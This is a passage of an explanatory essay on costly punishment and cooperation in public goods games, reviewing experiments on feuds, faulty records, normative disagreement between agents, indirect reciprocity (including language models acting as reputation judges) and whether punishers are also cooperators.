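Herrmann and colleagues compared their results with surveys of the wider population. Antisocial punishment was harsher in societies where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weak. The participants came from sixteen pools of students, which is a narrow basis for judging whole nations. But the experiment does show that the same rules can produce effective enforcement in one population and waste in another, so a designer cannot predict from the rules alone which a punishment stage will produce.

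### Counter-punishment and feuds

Punishers were anonymous in these experiments, as they rarely are in ordinary life, so nobody could take revenge on a known person. Suppose that the defector in the worked round, left with 26 tokens after being punished, spends 2 on punishing each of the three contributors. He falls to 20, each of them falls from 22 to 16, and welfare drops from 92 to 68. Even if he contributes fully from then on, the group needs four rounds instead of two to catch up with where it would have been if it had left him alone.

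Nikiforakis (2008) and Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) had already found in the laboratory that such responses matter. Engelmann and Nikiforakis asked whether a long game could still make punishment worthwhile when players can retaliate. They put 120 students in Melbourne into thirty groups of four, and each group played thirty rounds of the game with the usual payoffs. Ten groups could not punish. Ten had a single punishment stage and new identity numbers every round, as in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's experiment. In the last ten, players saw who had punished whom and could keep punishing each other within a round until nobody was willing and able to continue. These players kept the same identity numbers in every round, so they could carry grudges from one round to the next.

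| Average per player per round | No punishment | One anonymous stage | Open-ended punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–15 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Contribution, rounds 16–30 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Spent on punishing, rounds 1–15 | – | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Spent on punishing, rounds 16–30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

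With one anonymous punishment stage, punishment again raised earnings in the long run. Spending on it fell by about 70% from the first half to the second, when players earned 5 tokens a round more than those who could not punish. With open-ended punishment, contributions were nearly as high, but spending on punishment fell by only about a quarter. In the second half, the extra contributions were worth 4.8 tokens per player per round, but punishment destroyed 3.2 tokens of that gain. The remaining advantage over groups without punishment was not statistically significant.

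About 41% of the spending on punishment in the open-ended groups came after the first punishment stage. Some of it may have been aimed at other targets, such as members who had failed to punish, but Nikiforakis and Engelmann had earlier found that players often used the later stages to retaliate. The threat of retaliation also discouraged people from punishing. Defectors received significantly less punishment in the first stage than in the anonymous groups. A low rate of punishment can therefore mean that nobody needs it or that people are afraid to use it, and an evaluator also has to look at contributions to tell which.

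Most groups did not feud. Two of the ten accounted for most of the persistently high spending, which peaked between rounds 20 and 23. Nikiforakis and Engelmann's 2011 experiment, *Altruistic Punishment and the Threat of Feuds*, lasted only ten rounds and had no feuds that long. They suspect that the longer game gave feuds more time to develop. If so, a long game, which makes punishment profitable when nobody can retaliate, also gives people more opportunity to feud when they can retaliate.

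With only ten groups in each condition, the difference in earnings between anonymous and open-ended punishment was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that retaliation lowered earnings. A gain in earnings that was clear under anonymity was no longer detectable when punishment was open-ended. The open-ended groups also had both extra stages and lasting identities, so their effects cannot be separated. Still, two feuding groups out of ten matter to anyone who wants to avoid rare but severe conflicts, and an average over all the groups would hide them.

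### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Guala objects that there is no evidence that costly punishment by peers sustains cooperation in small egalitarian societies. The objection concerns how often people punish this way outside the laboratory, as they do inside it. Gächter's account of the long games implies one answer, which is that if the threat of punishment is enough, anthropologists will see little punishment in a well-functioning community because little occurs. This answer is reasonable but hard to test, because observers can't see the threat until somebody breaks a norm.

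Experimenters have deliberately broken norms in front of strangers to see whether they would punish the violation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a 2012 field experiment by Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, in which fear of counter-punishment was an important reason people did not punish. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) then varied the seriousness of the violation in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*. In the laboratory, players punish larger shortfalls in contributions more heavily, as Fehr and Gächter found in Zurich. In the field, people were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, whether by confronting the offender or by withholding help later, but they worried more about counter-punishment when the violation was more serious.

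These results partly support Guala. Some people do punish strangers in real life even when it leaves them worse off, so the behaviour is not only a product of the laboratory. But their punishment falls furthest short of what deterrence would require when the offence is worst. In evolutionary models of punishment, cooperation evolves only if worse offences draw heavier punishment, and these people did not punish worse offences more heavily.

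Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the danger of feuds may help explain why groups often give the power to punish to a few members, such as the police or the head of a department. That fits Guala's view that cooperation depends mostly on institutions. But courts and police may do more than replace punishment by peers. Herrmann and colleagues found that peers punished contributors less where the rule of law was strong, so these institutions may also keep peer punishment aimed at defectors.

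### The conditions that decide the result

Most of these experiments changed one condition and held the rest constant, so it is hard to tell which conditions matter most. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 conditions at once, with 7,100 participants in 360 settings. Each setting with punishment was paired with one that was identical except that it had no punishment. In a second wave, run to check the results of the first, the effect of punishment on efficiency ranged from a 29% rise (from 0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% fall (from 0.72 to 0.40). On average in that wave, punishment lowered efficiency slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68, though this effect was not quite statistically significant.

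The average may be poor partly because players already contributed about three-quarters of their endowment without punishment. Punishment can help most where cooperation is failing. With the payoffs of the worked round, the first wave's rise of 7 percentage points is 1.4 tokens, which is worth 0.84 tokens to the group, enough to offset about 0.2 tokens of punishment per player per round. In Melbourne, where Herrmann and colleagues' students contributed only 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it, the gain would offset nearly 1.4 tokens of punishment.

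In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Rand (2026) ranks the conditions that best predicted whether punishment would help. The top five were, in order, whether players could communicate, whether tokens started in the common project or in private hands, whether players could contribute any amount or only all or nothing, how long the game lasted, and whether players could see one another's earnings. The cost and force of a punishment were not among the five, although Alsobay and colleagues varied both. The effects of many conditions also depended on other conditions. For instance, how much a longer game helped depended on whether the players could talk.

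Longer games therefore favour punishment but do not guarantee a gain. In Gächter, Renner and Sefton's experiment, groups gained from punishment over fifty rounds but not over ten. In Melbourne, groups gained over thirty rounds when punishers were anonymous, but showed no detectable gain when those punished could retaliate. When each unit a punisher spends does more harm to the target, groups that punish defectors can deter them at lower cost, but groups that punish contributors or feud lose more. Of the four conditions, the choice of target is the one an evaluator can observe most directly in a single agent. The others depend mostly on the game, so the same readiness to punish can raise welfare in one test and lower it in another.

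## What if agents disagree about who defected?

To punish defectors, an agent has to know what the others did and what they ought to have done. In most of the experiments above, players saw every contribution correctly, and the researchers judged all players by one standard, how much they gave. When agents lack correct information or a shared norm, one that is just as ready to punish defectors will sometimes punish cooperators, who may then see the punisher as the defector.

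### Two tit-for-tat players who make mistakes

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If Ann and Bob both play this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0), and neither makes mistakes, they always cooperate and each earn 3 per round. Now suppose each move flips by accident with a small probability e.

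Say Ann means to cooperate but defects. In the next round Bob copies her defection while she copies his cooperation, and from then on they swap roles every round. Each alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. Another mistake will break this pattern, but it is as likely to hurt as to help. Both return to cooperating if the player due to defect cooperates by accident, but if the player due to cooperate defects, both keep defecting and earn 1 each per round until someone makes another mistake.

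To find the long-run average, write the four joint states as CC, CD, DC and DD, with Ann's move first. When nobody slips, CC leads to CC, CD to DC, DC to CD, and DD to DD, so each state follows from exactly one other state or from itself. One slip changes one of the two moves, and two slips change both. If all four states are equally likely in one round, the probability of any particular state in the next is

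¼[(1 − e)² + 2e(1 − e) + e²] = ¼.

Once the four states are equally likely, they therefore remain so, and because slips can lead from any state to any other, the probabilities approach equality wherever the players start. In the long run, each player cooperates half the time and earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round. As *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out, two players choosing at random would earn the same.

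This result is the same however rare mistakes are. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline, since with error rate e, the chance that a player cooperates in round t is ½[1 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ]. If 1% of moves flip, cooperation is still at 91% in round 10, so an evaluator who ran only ten rounds would see little wrong, but it falls to 68% by round 50 and 57% by round 100.

A generous tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates after a defection. If Ann and Bob each forgive 30% of defections and 1% of moves flip, cooperation settles at about 97% and each earns about 2.97 points per round. If they forgive only 10%, the figures are 92% and 2.91. But a partner can exploit a player who is too generous. If he defects once, he gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round unless she forgives him. If she forgives a share g of defections, his expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is less than his gain of 2 once g exceeds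 one third.

A contrite player accepts retaliation for her own mistakes. After defecting by accident, Ann lets Bob defect once and keeps cooperating. The pair earns 10 points over those two rounds instead of 12, then returns to mutual cooperation. At the same error rate, each player averages about 2.98 points per round. Wu and Axelrod (1995) concluded from tournaments, simulations and theory that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, and contrition against players who have. But contrition depends on Ann knowing that she defected. If Bob misreads a cooperative move as a defection, she takes his retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates herself, and each believes that the other started it.

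In the ten-round match against a determined defector, withdrawing cooperation left an agent better off than costly punishment did. Costly punishment can do better when players make mistakes. If two players always mean to cooperate, respond to each defection by spending 1 point to take 3 from the other, and have 1% of their moves flip by mistake, they earn about 2.95 each per round. This is far more than two tit-for-tat players earn, because the punishment does not set off another defection. The advantage lasts only while both players accept being punished, since counter-punishment would start a feud.

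In a test without mistakes, any of these players would cooperate with a copy of itself in every round. An evaluator who then ranked them by how reliably they retaliate against defection would put tit-for-tat above generous tit-for-tat, even though the generous version does better once mistakes occur.

### Punishing on a faulty record

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested how wrong information affects punishment in groups. They put 339 students in Sydney into fixed groups of three for fifty rounds. In each round a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid 10 tokens to every member. Some groups saw accurate records. In others, one contribution in ten appeared as no contribution, and the players knew this could happen. Defectors never appeared as contributors. In the groups that could punish, each token a player spent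 on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, or 6 in a stronger version.

| Records | Punishment | Contribution | Spent on punishing | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.6 | – | 22.8 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| Faulty | None | 4.0 | – | 22.0 |
| Faulty | Regular | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
| Faulty | Strong | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

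(The figures are averages per player per round.)

With regular punishment, faulty records more than doubled what players spent on punishing. Compared with groups that had faulty records but no punishment, players gained 2.8 tokens each per round from higher contributions and lost 5.8 to punishment. They ended up with less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. This loss is significant at the 5% level in a regression, but not in a direct comparison of group averages (p = 0.32). There is stronger evidence that errors in the record lowered earnings among groups with regular punishment (p = 0.024). With strong punishment, earnings recovered to roughly the level of groups without punishment.

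When an agent punishes every bad record and some records are wrong, a larger share of the agents it punishes are innocent the better its group cooperates. Under regular punishment with faulty records, players contributed 48% of the time. Out of 100 decisions, 52 were real defections and about 5 were contributions that looked like defections, so roughly one recorded defector in twelve was innocent. Under strong punishment, players contributed 80% of the time, and the innocent share was about 29%. In a group where everybody contributes, every recorded defector is innocent.

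The students did not become more lenient when they knew that records could be wrong. Under regular punishment, recorded defectors received an average of 2.2 punishment points with faulty records and 1.3 with accurate ones, though this difference was not significant. Contributors who were punished tended to contribute less in the next round. They still did so when their record had been wrong, but the drop was smaller, perhaps because they could see why the others had punished them.

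One safeguard is to require agreement before anyone is punished. In a later experiment, Ambrus and Greiner (2015, *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*) let group members decide by majority vote whether to punish someone. Voting led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than individual punishment, whether or not the records were accurate, mainly because it curbed antisocial punishment. But a vote cannot correct a wrong record that all the voters share.

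### Two reasonable norms

Agents with perfect information can still disagree about what counts as defecting. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several outcomes that benefit both players, where each player prefers a different one. In the simplest, two players simultaneously choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one earns 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they earn 2 each. If they choose differently, they earn nothing.

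If both players choose Bach, their total payoff is 5, compared with 4 if both choose Stravinsky, but the worse-off player gets 1 instead of 2. A utilitarian agent, which maximises the total, will therefore hold out for Bach, while an egalitarian agent, which maximises the smaller payoff, will hold out for Stravinsky. As long as neither gives way, both earn 0 in every round. Yet either agent could defend its norm as impartial, since neither norm depends on which player is which.

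Stastny and colleagues define a norm as covering how to behave, how to recognise a deviation and how to punish one. Agents with different norms may therefore disagree about whether a punishment was justified. For example, in a second game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which yields the largest total payoff but favours one player. A player can collect other coins alone. Under a norm that gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged player may take some of these without retaliation. An agent that enforces the largest total payoff would treat this as defection and punish it, but under the partner's norm that punishment is itself a violation.

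Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In one training method, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishing policy, and switches to punishing when it detects a deviation. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two games with competing norms, they did slightly worse when they shared a norm and much worse when they did not. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents classified some moves as defection and punished them, although the partner was pursuing an impartial norm. In the concert game, they did not mistake the disagreement for defection, but they had no way to resolve it.

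As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tried giving an agent a list of acceptable norms. When its partner deviates, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits another norm on the list. If so, the agent draws a norm from the list again. Otherwise, it punishes the partner. Pairs then failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

A flexible agent that is willing to follow either norm ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so the partner gains by being stubborn. The agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell whether a partner really has a different idea of fairness or only claims to.

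Evaluators have to choose a norm too. If they measure the share of the best possible total, two agents who settle on Stravinsky score 4/5. If they measure the smaller payoff, two agents who settle on Bach score 1/2. Stastny and colleagues score each pair on every welfare measure under consideration and keep the highest result. With these two measures, both agreements score 1 and failure to agree scores 0.

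### Judging someone who refuses to help

Even observers who agree on who defected may disagree about how others should treat the defector. Theorists study this in models of indirect reciprocity, where agents help those with good reputations and earn reputations by how they treat others. A donor meets a recipient and decides whether to help at a loss to itself. An observer then gives the donor a good or bad reputation.

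Under all the usual rules, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. The rules differ over bad recipients. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, compare several, including these three:

| Rule | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Sign of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
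| Image scoring | Bad reputation | Good reputation | Negative |
| Simple standing | Good reputation | Good reputation | Zero |
| Stern judging | Good reputation | Bad reputation | Positive |

Observers who use image scoring condemn the refusal, those who use simple standing excuse it, and those who use stern judging require it. The last column shows whether refusing gives the donor a worse, equal or better reputation than helping would have. Its signs are for withdrawing cooperation, which the donor can do without giving anything up, and an observer might judge costly punishment differently.

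Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, so the next donor refuses her and gets a bad reputation too. Bad reputations spread, and cooperation eventually collapses. Researchers systematically searched 4,096 candidate rules and identified eight that support cooperation especially well, known as the leading eight. They include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. The theory is therefore a reason not to give such refusals a negative sign, but it doesn't settle whether the sign should be zero or positive.

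Further models have not settled that choice. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated competition between groups, and stern judging emerged. They credit its lack of ambiguity, since it punishes implacably but forgives promptly. Sasaki and colleagues favour a rule called Staying, under which observers do not judge a donor who meets a bad recipient, so her reputation stays the same. Its sign is also zero, as under simple standing, but observers abstain instead of approving whether she helps or refuses. In their model, agents who help only good recipients can take over a population of defectors from a very small start under Staying, if observers rarely err. Under the other rules, they must first make up at least c/b of the population, where c is the cost of helping and b the benefit to the recipient. That is half the population if helping costs 1 and is worth 2.

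### Refusing help or paying to punish

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, gave the donor a third option besides helping or refusing, which was to give up α so that the recipient loses β. They examined all 64 rules that observers can base on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Only two strategies could sustain cooperation: helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, or helping good recipients and punishing bad ones. The rules that sustain costly punishment give a bad reputation to anyone who refuses a bad recipient instead of punishing them, so second-order free-riders lose their good standing.

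Let μ be the probability that an observer assigns the wrong reputation, and let q = 1 − 2μ measure accuracy, so that q is 0 when reputations are random. Refusing to help keeps cooperation stable if q > c/b, and costly punishment does so if q > max(c, α)/(b + β). Costly punishment can work with less accurate observers because an agent with a bad reputation is punished as well as refused help.

But if everyone follows the rule, everyone deserves a good reputation, and the only agents with bad ones have them by mistake. All the punishment falls on them. In each meeting, the donor helps with probability 1 − μ, which creates b − c, and punishes with probability μ, which destroys α + β. The average gain per meeting, adding up both players, is

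(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

If donors refuse instead of punishing, the second term disappears. Ohtsuki and colleagues illustrate the gains with b = 2, c = 1, α = ½ and β = 2.

| Wrong reputations (μ) | Accuracy (q) | Donors refuse | Donors punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 26% | 0.48 | Not stable | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.40 | Not stable | −0.05 |

When q is above ½, refusing is stable and does better than punishing. Below 3/7, punishing destroys more than helping creates, and the population would do better if nobody helped or punished anyone. Costly punishment is the best stable arrangement only when q is between 3/7 and ½, and even there the gain never exceeds 0.125 per meeting. If punishment takes 2.5 or more from its target, this range disappears.

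The model assumes that everybody shares one opinion of each agent. When Ohtsuki and colleagues let agents form their own opinions, errors could destroy cooperation unless the agents gossiped enough to agree again. The model's agents also interact only in pairs, so the result does not carry over to public goods games, where withdrawing cooperation hurts bystanders.

### Verdicts from language models

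*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models cooperation in groups. Three players meet once, and each decides whether to contribute to a common pool, knowing the others' reputations. The researchers searched 262,144 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting. The 128 that best sustained cooperation shared a core that the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute when both partners have good reputations, and a good player should withhold when exactly one partner has a bad reputation.

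They then asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as observers. Each question described the reputations of a player and the player's two partners, along with the player's choice, and the model had to approve or disapprove. The researchers asked about each of the twelve possible situations 50 times. They called the two actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not sway the answers.

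With only this basic information, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as an observer using image scoring would. Wei and colleagues also tried two fuller prompts, one describing what the leading eight have in common and one stating the aim of sustaining cooperation and deterring free-riding. Both prompts made the models more likely to approve of withholding and less likely to approve of contributing, most clearly when both partners had bad reputations. When exactly one partner had a bad reputation, the models approved of a good player's withholding in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models tend to be too forgiving.

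That conclusion calls for caution. The options had neutral labels but loaded descriptions, such as the one saying that a player who chose X would "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome". The prompt about deterring free-riders stated that withholding from players with a bad status can be acceptable, so the models may have shifted partly because they were following a hint. Fifty answers to one wording, with the models' randomness setting at zero, are little evidence of how the models would respond to other wordings. The researchers also didn't ask about costly punishment or test whether the models would act on their own verdicts.

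The standard of comparison is also open to dispute. An observer who disapproves of withholding from a pair with one good and one bad partner may be protecting the good one. The researchers found 656 combinations that sustained cooperation when contributions were doubled, but only 128 of them followed the "one bad, halt" principle. The other 528 failed to sustain cooperation when the gain from contributing was small.

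Still, the default matters when a language model grades other agents' conduct. Unless the evaluator specifies a norm, a grader that answered as these two did would count withdrawing cooperation against an agent, and would rate an unconditional cooperator above an agent that stops helping defectors.

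## Are the people who punish defectors also the people who cooperate?

A strong reciprocator both cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors. A cooperativeness score describes an individual rather than the effects of punishment on a group. An evaluator who includes punishment in the score assumes that agents who punish defectors more also contribute more, help more and return more favours. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption on people, and most of their results go against it.

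### What one more item does to a score

Suppose an evaluator measures three kinds of cooperation, puts the scores on a common scale and adds them up. Each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.4, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. The evaluator then adds a fourth score, for punishing defectors, which has the same correlation q with each of the other three.

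| | Contributing | Helping | Returning favours | Punishing defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | q |
| Helping | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | q |
| Returning favours | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | q |
| Punishing defectors | q | q | q | 1 |

Psychologists usually measure a score's consistency with Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Alpha is roughly the expected correlation between this score and a second score made from the same number of similar items. The three cooperation items alone have an alpha of 0.67. Adding the fourth item changes alpha as follows.

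| Correlation of punishing with the other items (q) | Alpha if punishing adds to the score | Alpha if punishing subtracts from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.73 |

Punishment fits the score when its sign matches the sign of its correlation with cooperation. If the two are uncorrelated, adding punishment makes the score less consistent with either sign. In this example, adding punishment with a positive sign keeps alpha at 0.67 or above only if q is at least 0.27.

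When q is zero, the total is also hard to interpret, because it can be the same for two agents that anyone choosing a partner would want to tell apart. An agent that is one standard deviation above average on all three kinds of cooperation and average in punishing gets the same total as an agent that is average in cooperating and three standard deviations above average in punishing.

### Do cooperative people punish more?

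Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, found that people's tendency to cooperate was not correlated with punishing those who broke a norm. They collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and in tasks outside the games. Participants' choices were also strongly correlated with choices they made an average of 124 days later. People therefore seem to have a general and lasting tendency to give something up to benefit others, and a cooperativeness score depends on such a tendency.

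*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) reports a similar pattern in a far larger sample, the roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries who took the Global Preferences Survey. The survey measured positive reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, and negative reciprocity, the tendency to retaliate against unfair treatment. The questions on negative reciprocity included whether people would punish someone for treating others unfairly, even if it left them worse off. Altruism, trust and positive reciprocity were correlated with one another, but negative reciprocity was not part of this group.

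In the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a long-running household survey, questions about the two kinds of reciprocity also formed two separate factors, meaning that answers were correlated within each set but not across them. Among about 20,000 respondents, the correlation between the two scales was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.016. Correcting for random measurement error, which can hide a real correlation, only widened the interval to between −0.018 and 0.023. A correlation this small corresponds to the middle row of the table above. However, the German questions on negative reciprocity are mostly about avenging wrongs to oneself, and people's answers may not match how they would treat a defector in a group.

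In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing, so a person who rejects an unfair offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Theorists of strong reciprocity had treated these rejections as important evidence for their view. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, compared them with the same people's behaviour in three games that measure giving, trust and cooperation. People who rejected unfair offers were no more or less likely than those who accepted them to behave generously in the other games, or to repay someone who had trusted them. Their later answers to questions suggested that they rejected offers to avoid accepting an inferior status. This result bears more directly on the theorists'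 evidence than on punishment in public goods games, because an unfair proposer is not quite a defector when nobody has yet cooperated with him.

*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that people who had donated a kidney were no more likely than a comparison group to punish unfair offers by rejecting them. If punishing were a form of altruism, people who make such exceptional sacrifices for others should do more of it. People who described themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire did punish more, but the donors and the comparison group did not differ on that questionnaire. An evaluator who relied on self-descriptions would therefore have found a link between altruism and punishing that did not appear when the researchers compared people by what they had done.

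Some evidence suggests that punishing and cooperating are negatively correlated. When Roberts and colleagues questioned museum visitors about an imaginary cheat, less agreeable people were angrier with him and keener to punish him. Each additional point of agreeableness was associated with a 0.73-point drop in desire to punish, on a nine-point scale. Less agreeable people were also more likely to say they would give up something of their own to punish him. But the researchers measured agreeableness with only two questions, which had an alpha of 0.11. By the formula above, the two answers had a correlation of only about 0.06, so the questions hardly measured a single trait. The study is therefore weak support for giving punishment a negative sign.

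### Free-riders who punish

In many public goods experiments, the people who contribute most also do most of the punishing. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) explain in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* why this can be misleading evidence that a single trait underlies both. A selfish player may contribute because she fears punishment, and a cooperative player may contribute little because she expects others to do the same. Contributions made under the threat of punishment therefore do not show who would cooperate without it.

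Weber and colleagues measured willingness to cooperate and willingness to punish separately. In the first of two studies, 184 students in Nottingham stated how much of their 20 tokens they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. Because they answered for each case, their expectations about the others could not affect the result. About 49% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 27% were free-riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. The researchers left the rest out of the analysis.

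The students then played a single round with new partners. Without a punishment stage, conditional cooperators contributed an average of 7.4 tokens and free-riders 1.9. When there was a punishment stage, free-riders contributed nearly as much as conditional cooperators. Both groups' contributions fit the theory of strong reciprocity. The theory also implied that free-riders would not punish, because they could gain nothing from it in a single round.

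They punished about as much as the conditional cooperators did. A second study, with 272 students, had the same result at two prices. The table covers students who faced someone who had contributed less than they had.

| Target's loss per unit spent | Conditional cooperators who punished | Free-riders who punished | Average spent by conditional cooperators | Average spent by free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
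| 2 (first study) | 17 of 39 (44%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 3 (second study) | 37 of 62 (60%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 (second study) | 16 of 56 (29%) | 9 of 23 (39%) | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Across both studies by Weber and colleagues, 25 of 47 free-riders punished (53%), as did 70 of 157 conditional cooperators (45%). These counts follow from the published percentages and test results. The comparison includes few free-riders, so allowing for chance, their true rate could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower than the conditional cooperators' to 25 points higher. The studies clearly refute the prediction that free-riders never punish, but they cannot rule out a small difference between the groups in either direction.

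The comparison also omits about half of the free-riders, because a player who contributes nothing can't meet anyone who contributed less. The free-riders in the table are mostly those whom the threat of punishment had already persuaded to contribute. This fits Weber and colleagues' explanation that once people contribute, for whatever reason, they resent those who do not. Free-riders reported about as much anger at low contributors as conditional cooperators did, and in both groups those who felt more anger spent more on punishing.

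Weber and colleagues added the 1:1 price to find out whether free-riders punish only to narrow the gap between themselves and the defector. Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness allows for this motive because it has separate parameters for how much a person dislikes having less than others and how much she dislikes having more. Someone who dislikes only having less will punish a defector who is ahead of her but will not contribute out of fairness. If she has 24 tokens and the defector has 44, spending 2 at a price of 3:1 narrows the gap from 20 to 16. At 1:1 the gap remains 20, so she has no reason to punish. Since 39% of the free-riders in the table punished at that price, a dislike of having less cannot be their only motive.

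The two groups did differ in when they punished. In the first study, when the rest of the group had contributed a lot, conditional cooperators became more likely to punish a defector and free-riders became less likely to. Weber and colleagues suggest that conditional cooperators saw high contributions as a sign of a norm worth enforcing. If so, an evaluator could learn more from when an agent punishes than from how much it punishes.

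### The same punishment from different dispositions

People who punish a defector may also have quite different aims from one another. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) tried to distinguish these aims in a study of 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, using samples chosen to represent each population. Each participant played six short games in which another player either stole £0.20 or did nothing, and the participant could then pay £0.10 to take £0.30 from that player. Participants decided in advance what to do in either case, so each made twelve decisions.

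The games differed in ways that should matter to some punishers and not to others. In one, the thief was poorer than the participant even after stealing, in another the two ended up equal, and in a third the thief came out ahead. In the other games, a computer decided whether the theft took place, punishing took only £0.10 from its target, or the thief robbed a third person. Claessens and colleagues worked out the choices that each of nine strategies implied across the twelve decisions, then counted the people whose choices matched a strategy exactly.

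| Strategy | When the person punishes | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Never | 43.4% |
| Egalitarian | When it makes everyone's payoffs more equal | 6.8% |
| Avoid having less | When it stops the target from ending up ahead of the punisher | 6.4% |
| Norm-enforcing | When someone chooses to steal, from anybody | 1.2% |
| Deterrent | When someone chooses to steal from the punisher | 0.7% |
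| Revenge | When the punisher loses money to a theft, even one the computer chose | 0.5% |
| Competitive | Whenever it improves the punisher's relative position | 0.2% |
| Seek having more | When it puts the punisher ahead of the target | 0.1% |
| Antisocial | Only when the other player did not steal | 0% |
| No exact match | – | 40.6% |

In the game where the thief came out ahead, the participant had £0.50 left and the thief had £0.70. Punishing brought both to £0.40. Six of the nine strategies involve punishing the thief here: egalitarian, avoid having less, norm-enforcing, deterrent, revenge and competitive. An evaluator who used only this game could not tell these six strategies apart, although they lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If a thief were still poorer than the participant after stealing, an egalitarian would not punish him but a norm-enforcer would. A competitive punisher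 would also have paid to harm a player who stole nothing.

The shares are less certain. People may have meant to follow a strategy but made mistakes. If they made a mistake in one decision out of twenty, 46% would fail to match their own strategy over twelve decisions, which is more than the share that matched none. Deterrence may also be rare here because players never met again, so punishing could not change how anyone treated them later. 38% of participants also did not believe their choices affected real people's money.

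Mixed motives can also hide relations between cooperating and punishing. In a separate task, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who divided it more generously were more likely to follow the never-punish strategy, but also more likely to follow the egalitarian one. The first tendency reduces punishing among generous people and the second increases it, so the two can offset each other in a single correlation between generosity and punishing.

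### What a correlation cannot settle

Punishment can still support cooperation in a group even if the people who punish are no more likely than others to cooperate unprompted. In the four-player game described at the beginning, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. Suppose half of all people would contribute without any threat, and half would spend 3 tokens to punish anyone who contributes nothing. Suppose also that the two dispositions are independent, so that punishers are as likely as anyone else to contribute without a threat.

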